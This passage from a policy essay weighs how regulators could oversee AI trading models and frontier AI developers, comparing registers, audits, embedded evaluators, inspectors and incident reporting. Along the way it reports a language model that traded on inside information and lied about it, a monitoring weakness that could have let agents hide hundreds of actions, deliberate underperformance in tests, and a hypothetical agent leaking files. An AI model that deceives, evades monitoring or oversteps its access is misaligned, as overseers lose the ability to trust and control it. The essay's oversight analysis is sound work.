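| How much of the bond each firm holds | Often available from the firm's reports, or on request |
| Which firms use the same model | Surveys, at most once a year and often voluntary |
| At what price the model sells | No direct measure |
| How the ten firms' models affect each other | No direct measure, and no stress tests of it |

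Only a few authorities collect information on whether AI makes firms trade alike. The FSB says there is still "little empirical evidence" that it affects markets. With so few authorities looking, the lack of evidence is weak reassurance, but the critics' fears also remain unproven.

Even counting the use of AI is difficult. Authorities define AI differently, and when firms modify a model they bought, some classify it as the supplier's and others as their own. A survey can therefore make firms that share a supplier look more independent than they are.

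Chatbot outages can provide indirect evidence of AI use that surveys miss. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volumes and price swings changed when ChatGPT was down. This suggests that enough investors used the chatbot to affect the market, although the method can't show who they were or what they used it for.

Britain has some of the richest data on AI use in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of responding firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Bank runs this survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the figure was 86% of 196 respondents in the latest round, published in October 2026. The mix of firms and the questions had changed, so the rise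 doesn't precisely measure growth in AI use. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was also voluntary, and a secretive trading firm has little reason to fill it in.

Of the 105 firms that answered the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, which should slow any rush to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt this will last, because a firm that removes people from its decisions can act faster than its competitors.

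Suppliers are concentrated, and became more so between 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 survey, outside companies had built a third of the AI applications, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most-named model suppliers accounted for 44% of those firms named, up from 18%. The top three's share was 73% for cloud computing and 33% for data, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Firms considered only about 16% of the applications built by outsiders highly important to their business, so much of this concentration may be in tools that aren't used for trading. To assess the risk of a run, a supervisor would need the shares for trading and cash management, which these totals don't give.

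The FSB suggests that open-weight models could make firms less dependent on any one supplier. A bank running such a model on its own servers would be safe from the supplier's outages. But if ten banks run the same open-weight model, they may still react in similar ways, and the supplier can no longer identify its users.

British officials have become more concerned. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude and amplify market swings (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The same month, the committee examined what could happen if many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). A parliamentary committee had earlier accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI, an accusation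 the Bank's deputy governor rejected in a letter (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also worries about heavy borrowing by AI companies and their high share prices. A crash in those shares would be a crisis involving AI companies rather than one caused by AI systems, and supervisors can follow it with ordinary market data.

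The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. That goes further than the American state laws on frontier models. Such reports could reveal an agent that placed a wrong order, but in the ten-firm example no model fails, so no firm would have anything to report.

Guidance for individual firms has the same limit. In October 2026 the FSB published 12 recommended practices for adopting AI (summarised in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026), but all ten firms could follow every one and still sell at the same time. The FSB recommends that boards be responsible for oversight and tells banks that agents may pursue goals in unexpected ways. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not write the June draft to deal with frontier models.

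### How long it took to explain the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation 147 days later, on 30 September.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* traced the crash largely to one mutual fund company's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. Each program followed its instructions, and the crash came from how they interacted.

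The regulators had detailed trading records and full legal powers. The futures records identified the accounts behind each trade, but the SEC had to assemble the records for shares from many exchanges. In 2012 it ordered the industry to build a single database, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. The explanation also changed in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it with large orders he never meant to complete. Researchers still disagree about how much he mattered.

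Investigators of a crash involving AI models would have similar records of who sold what and when. To learn why, they would also need the version of each model used, its instructions and the information it had at the time. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson co-directs, warns that such systems leave a limited audit trail. A firm might also have updated its model before anyone asked for the old version.

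But the Chicago exchange's software halted the 2010 fall within seconds by automatically pausing futures trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. An authority can therefore stop some crashes without understanding them. Danielsson cautions that AI systems that run a bank's daily business may be harder to stop, because switching them off could do more damage than leaving them on.

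### Remedies and their weaknesses

Danielsson and Uthemann's cheapest proposal is for supervisors to keep better records of which models each part of a bank uses, who supplied them and what data they learned from. The authors consider the treasury department, which manages a bank's cash, especially important. These records would show that the ten firms share a model, but not that the model sells at 95.

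Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links that would let a supervisor's AI query firms' systems about hypothetical situations, such as what they would do if the bond fell to 97, 96 or 95. The supervisor would add up the answers, work out the new price, and repeat the query. Firms would not have to hand over their underlying data. In the ten-firm example, the supervisor would discover the danger quickly.

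The Bank of England has tried something like this with people. In its "system-wide exploratory scenario", it asked banks, funds and insurers how they would react to a market shock, then let them adjust their answers as conditions changed. The exercise began in June 2023, and the Bank published the final report in November 2024. Automatic links could make such tests routine.

The links would work only if the answers were honest. Firms already arrange their business to look good under the rules, and could give the supervisor a more cautious version of their model than the one they use. The model's answers might also be misleading. In an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a language model instructed to make profits within the law traded on inside information and then lied about it. Supervisors could compare the answers with what each firm later did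 in real markets, but they would learn little from moderate shocks about how firms would behave in a severe one. A permanent link into many banks' systems would also be an attractive target for hackers.

Supervisors would need capable AI of their own to run such tests. The Systemic Risk Centre estimates that a high-quality private system would cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and doubts that most authorities could pay for one. Commercial systems are cheaper to use, but confidential data might leak, especially to a foreign supplier. The centre suggests working with domestic suppliers, but this would be hard in the many countries without a leading AI company.

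A supervisor that buys the same model as the banks may also make the same mistakes. If the model underestimates some risk, the banks take too much of it and the supervisor sees nothing wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data, which raises the cost further.

One proposed way around the legal limits on sharing data is federated learning. Each authority trains a copy of a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, which a central system combines into one model. The method already helps to detect fraud and money laundering. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates participants share, so the Systemic Risk Centre is too confident when it says there is "practically no way" to work back from the weights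 to the data. Engineers have defences against this, but lawyers would still have to agree that sharing the weights doesn't count as sharing the data. Federated learning also can't supply examples of crises that have never happened.

Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically when markets fall by a set amount, because officials who had to meet first would act too slowly. Suppose that, in the earlier example, these loans cut what a bank loses by staying through a crisis from 10 to 3. Staying is then better whenever (1 − q) − 3q > −1, so a bank would run only if it thought the chance of a crisis was above 50%, instead of 18%. The promise could prevent a run even if the central bank never had to lend.

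Central banks usually prefer not to say in advance when they will help, because a firm that knows it can borrow after a 10% fall may take more risk beforehand. A model that maximises profit may also find ways to exploit the trigger. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed lending facility would encourage both. He and Uthemann suggest requiring borrowers to pledge assets in advance and lending them less than those assets are worth. That would protect the central bank's money, but someone would still have to choose the price fall that triggers lending without knowing at what price the firms' models start to sell.

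## What would give authorities a view inside, and what would it cost?

A financial supervisor can ask a bank how its trading model would behave, but still has to trust the answer. AI regulators have the same problem and fewer powers. The proposed remedies differ in what missing information they provide, who can check it, whose incentives they change and what new risks they create.

### Three levels of access

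The most limited access lets an evaluator send requests to a model and read its answers. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Sending requests to a model shows what it can do in a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether the results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Testers may also not get to examine the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Britain's AISI could not properly test the final version.

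Evaluators who have the weights can also train away a model's refusals, compare copies saved at different stages of training, and look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. These methods are still new, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

Neither level reveals what an agent did last Tuesday. For that, evaluators need logs, alerts, incident records and staff who can explain them.

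| Question | Sending requests | Weights and internals | Logs and internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a hospital network? | Often | More reliably | Partly, from past tests |
| Is it hiding an ability? | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, from training records |
| Which other models does the company use? | No | No | Yes |
| Has an agent left its sandbox? | No | No | Yes, if the logs are complete |
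| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | No | No | Yes |

Most of what emergency services need to know is in the third column of answers, so they could leave the weights alone.

### Registering developers and models

Two states already have laws requiring developers to register. New York's register opens in January 2027, and Illinois will require something similar from the same date. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that large frontier developers must file a yearly statement naming their contacts. The state can divide the cost of running the law among them.

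A proposed register of internally used models would tell officials that a system like Kestrel exists. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They recommend a new risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. A register could use the same trigger, so that Kestrel's weekly versions would not each need a separate entry.

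Officials could not easily check that the list was complete. Cloud companies and hardware records might reveal a large training run, but not what the developer did with the resulting model. But employees would know. If hiding a model were illegal, whistleblower rules that cover suspected violations would protect those who reported it.

The new risk is theft, because spies could use a list of unreleased models to find targets. An entry with only a codename, a contact and a date of first use would reveal much less than a description of what the model can do.

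### Independent audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

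Officials learn from the audit whether a company does what its safety framework promises, which they don't know today. But an honest auditor can report full compliance with a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further for the largest companies. They would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework itself keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses a model internally, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent reviews.

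Six companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a single page that commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* calls the standards voluntary. Scott Kupor, one of the officials who lead the Force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. Unless officials used that power, an auditor's warning could reach the board without reaching the government.

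California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct by auditors. This would help the state spot bad auditors, but it would not show the state anything about a developer's models.

An annual audit is also slow, and the evidence may be gone by the time the auditor arrives. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint, such as a periodic audit, captures the combined risk when a system can change the code that other systems depend on.

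Many people object that a company won't keep hiring an auditor who embarrasses it, and financial history supports them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect auditors.

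Illinois has applied part of this lesson. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois already plans to charge developers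 fees, so it could pay auditors from a similar fund. Random assignment would be harder, because few people can yet audit a frontier developer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that auditors have only about a year and a half to build that expertise.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but no law requires either of them to keep the promise.

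Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company.

The arrangement with METR is much closer to the promise. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Three weeks later METR published the study that revealed three unreleased Anthropic models.

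Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the rules. Staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

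METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also disagreed with a company that gave it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

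On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. The terms come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
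- Transluce will spend about six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that are only in internal use.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the work but says that the access is nothing like an employee's, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

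Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees say less.

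Companies object mainly that secrets will leak. An evaluator who visits several laboratories could remember a valuable training method from one and pass it on to the next, even if laptops were restricted. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model designs for this reason, and METR's six evaluators may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

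But the companies already face the risk that people will take their secrets to a competitor. Any Anthropic employee could leave for one, and six evaluators would equal only about 0.1% of the company's workforce. Drug regulation is an older precedent. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the secrets of competing manufacturers every day, and federal law makes it a crime to reveal them.

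Capacity is a harder problem. Each METR evaluator would have to follow about 5,000 of the agents Anthropic runs at once. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

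Even examiners who find a problem may not prevent a crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. Embedded evaluators have less power than those supervisors. They can report what they find to the company and eventually to the public, but the published terms don't require them to notify an authority.

### Government inspectors

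Inspectors can demand records that evaluators have to request. The on-site inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can walk in unannounced, read a plant's records and watch its operators at work. The NRC also limits how long they stay at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

Inspectors at an AI company could use all three levels of access, check the company's claims themselves and report to an authority immediately. Managers would have less to gain from a vague answer, because an inspector could look up the details. The EU's AI Act already allows inspections of some companies' premises, but it does not station inspectors there. In the United States, the idea is a proposal. amuseonx reports that Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits are not enough.

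Critics warn that inspectors can come to share the interests of the industry they inspect. For example, officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted the reactor shut down for checks by the end of 2001 but then let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay in shutting the reactor down.

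The best reply is that this failure was discovered because somebody independent was checking the regulator. An AI inspectorate would also need independent checks, as well as limits on how soon inspectors could take jobs at the companies they had inspected.

Expertise costs money that AI regulators don't have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends more than $900 million a year and recovers nearly all of it in fees from the companies it regulates. Its spending is roughly 90 times the funding of America's AI testing centre. Even ten times the centre's funding would be about 0.12% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

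Fees can create pressure to finish reviews quickly. Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. An AI inspectorate could charge fees without promising to finish by a company's launch date.

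### Safe harbours for early reports

A safe harbour can also mean a smaller penalty for a company that reports its own failure early. For AI incidents, this is still a proposal. Authorities would learn from these reports that something has just gone wrong, which is the hardest fact for outsiders to get.

Suppose a law requires companies to report near misses and carries Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. If an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, staying silent costs the company an average of $100,000 in penalties. A report that leads to lawsuits or worries customers could easily cost more. A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting, while auditors or inspectors raise the cost of silence by making discovery more likely, and the two measures work better together.

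American environmental law has a model for rewarding self-reporting. Under a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency revised in 2000, a company that discovers its own violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of its fine. It may still have to give up any profit it made from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

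An AI version would need a shorter deadline, since OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about three days. It could require the company to warn any victim and to keep its logs so that officials can check the report. A company should also lose the protection if a victim or an official discovers the incident first, because otherwise it could wait to see whether anyone noticed. The main danger is that a company will report a serious failure as a minor one to escape punishment.

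### Rival states and smaller firms

Kupor warns that if the United States slows its AI development, its adversaries will not slow theirs. In its strongest form, this objection also applies to oversight. Researchers who answer inspectors' questions have less time for research, audit reports may describe weaknesses that a foreign spy can use, and a rival state takes on neither burden.

A register entry or an incident report takes very little time away from research, but a review that can block a release might take months.

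Rivals sometimes accept inspection too. For years China kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 the inspectors got full access for the first time. They found serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed. Chinese AI companies that want American customers might also accept inspection, but inspectors would still have no access to models on Chinese military networks.

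Smaller firms face little direct burden. Illinois's audit rule applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most demanding reviews for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

amuseonx worries about a less direct burden. If only three firms could do the reviews and each appointment took nine months, the queue would work like a ban for a growing company. Financial auditing has become about that concentrated, since four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies. The bill would have congressional auditors examine the market for reviewers every year. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for this system, expects competition between licensed reviewers to improve their methods, and stresses that the government could revoke a bad reviewer's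 licence.

Exempting small firms lets a hedge fund with modest revenue run a dangerous model without facing any of these checks.

### Who would hear about Kestrel, and when?

Suppose the Kestrel agent copies internal files to a public website on 3 April 2028, and an engineer notices on 6 April. Nobody is hurt, so the company would probably not have to report it as a critical safety incident in Illinois, whose General Assembly followed California's narrow definition.

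| Remedy | Status | Who gets a warning | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Law in New York and Illinois | Nobody | Never |
| Register of internal models | Proposal | Nobody, though officials know Kestrel exists | Never |
| Annual audit | Law in Illinois | The state, if the auditor considers the event a breach of the rules | Perhaps 30 January 2029 |
| Audit under the White House Accord | Promise | The company's board | No fixed date |
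| Embedded evaluators on Anthropic's terms | Promise | The evaluators, and later the public | From 6 April, if staff tell them |
| Embedded evaluators on OpenAI's terms | Promise | The evaluators, if the event is within their agreed scope | Uncertain |
| Resident inspector | Proposal | The regulator | 6 April, or earlier if the inspector sees an alert first |
| Near-miss rule with a 72-hour deadline and a safe harbour | Proposal | The authority | By 9 April |

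The audit date assumes that the auditor delivers the report on 31 December and the company uses its full 30 days. The state would then hear about the files 302 days after the agent copied them.

If the engineer notices nothing, the near-miss rule produces no report. An evaluator or inspector might still find the event by searching old logs, but that could take months, as it did with Anthropic's January break-in. If the agent had got around the monitoring, as OpenAI's agents could have done before August, the logs might have no record of the event.

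The website's owner might then be the first to notice. If the files carried the developer's name, the owner could call the state, and officials could check the register of developers to find out whom to phone.
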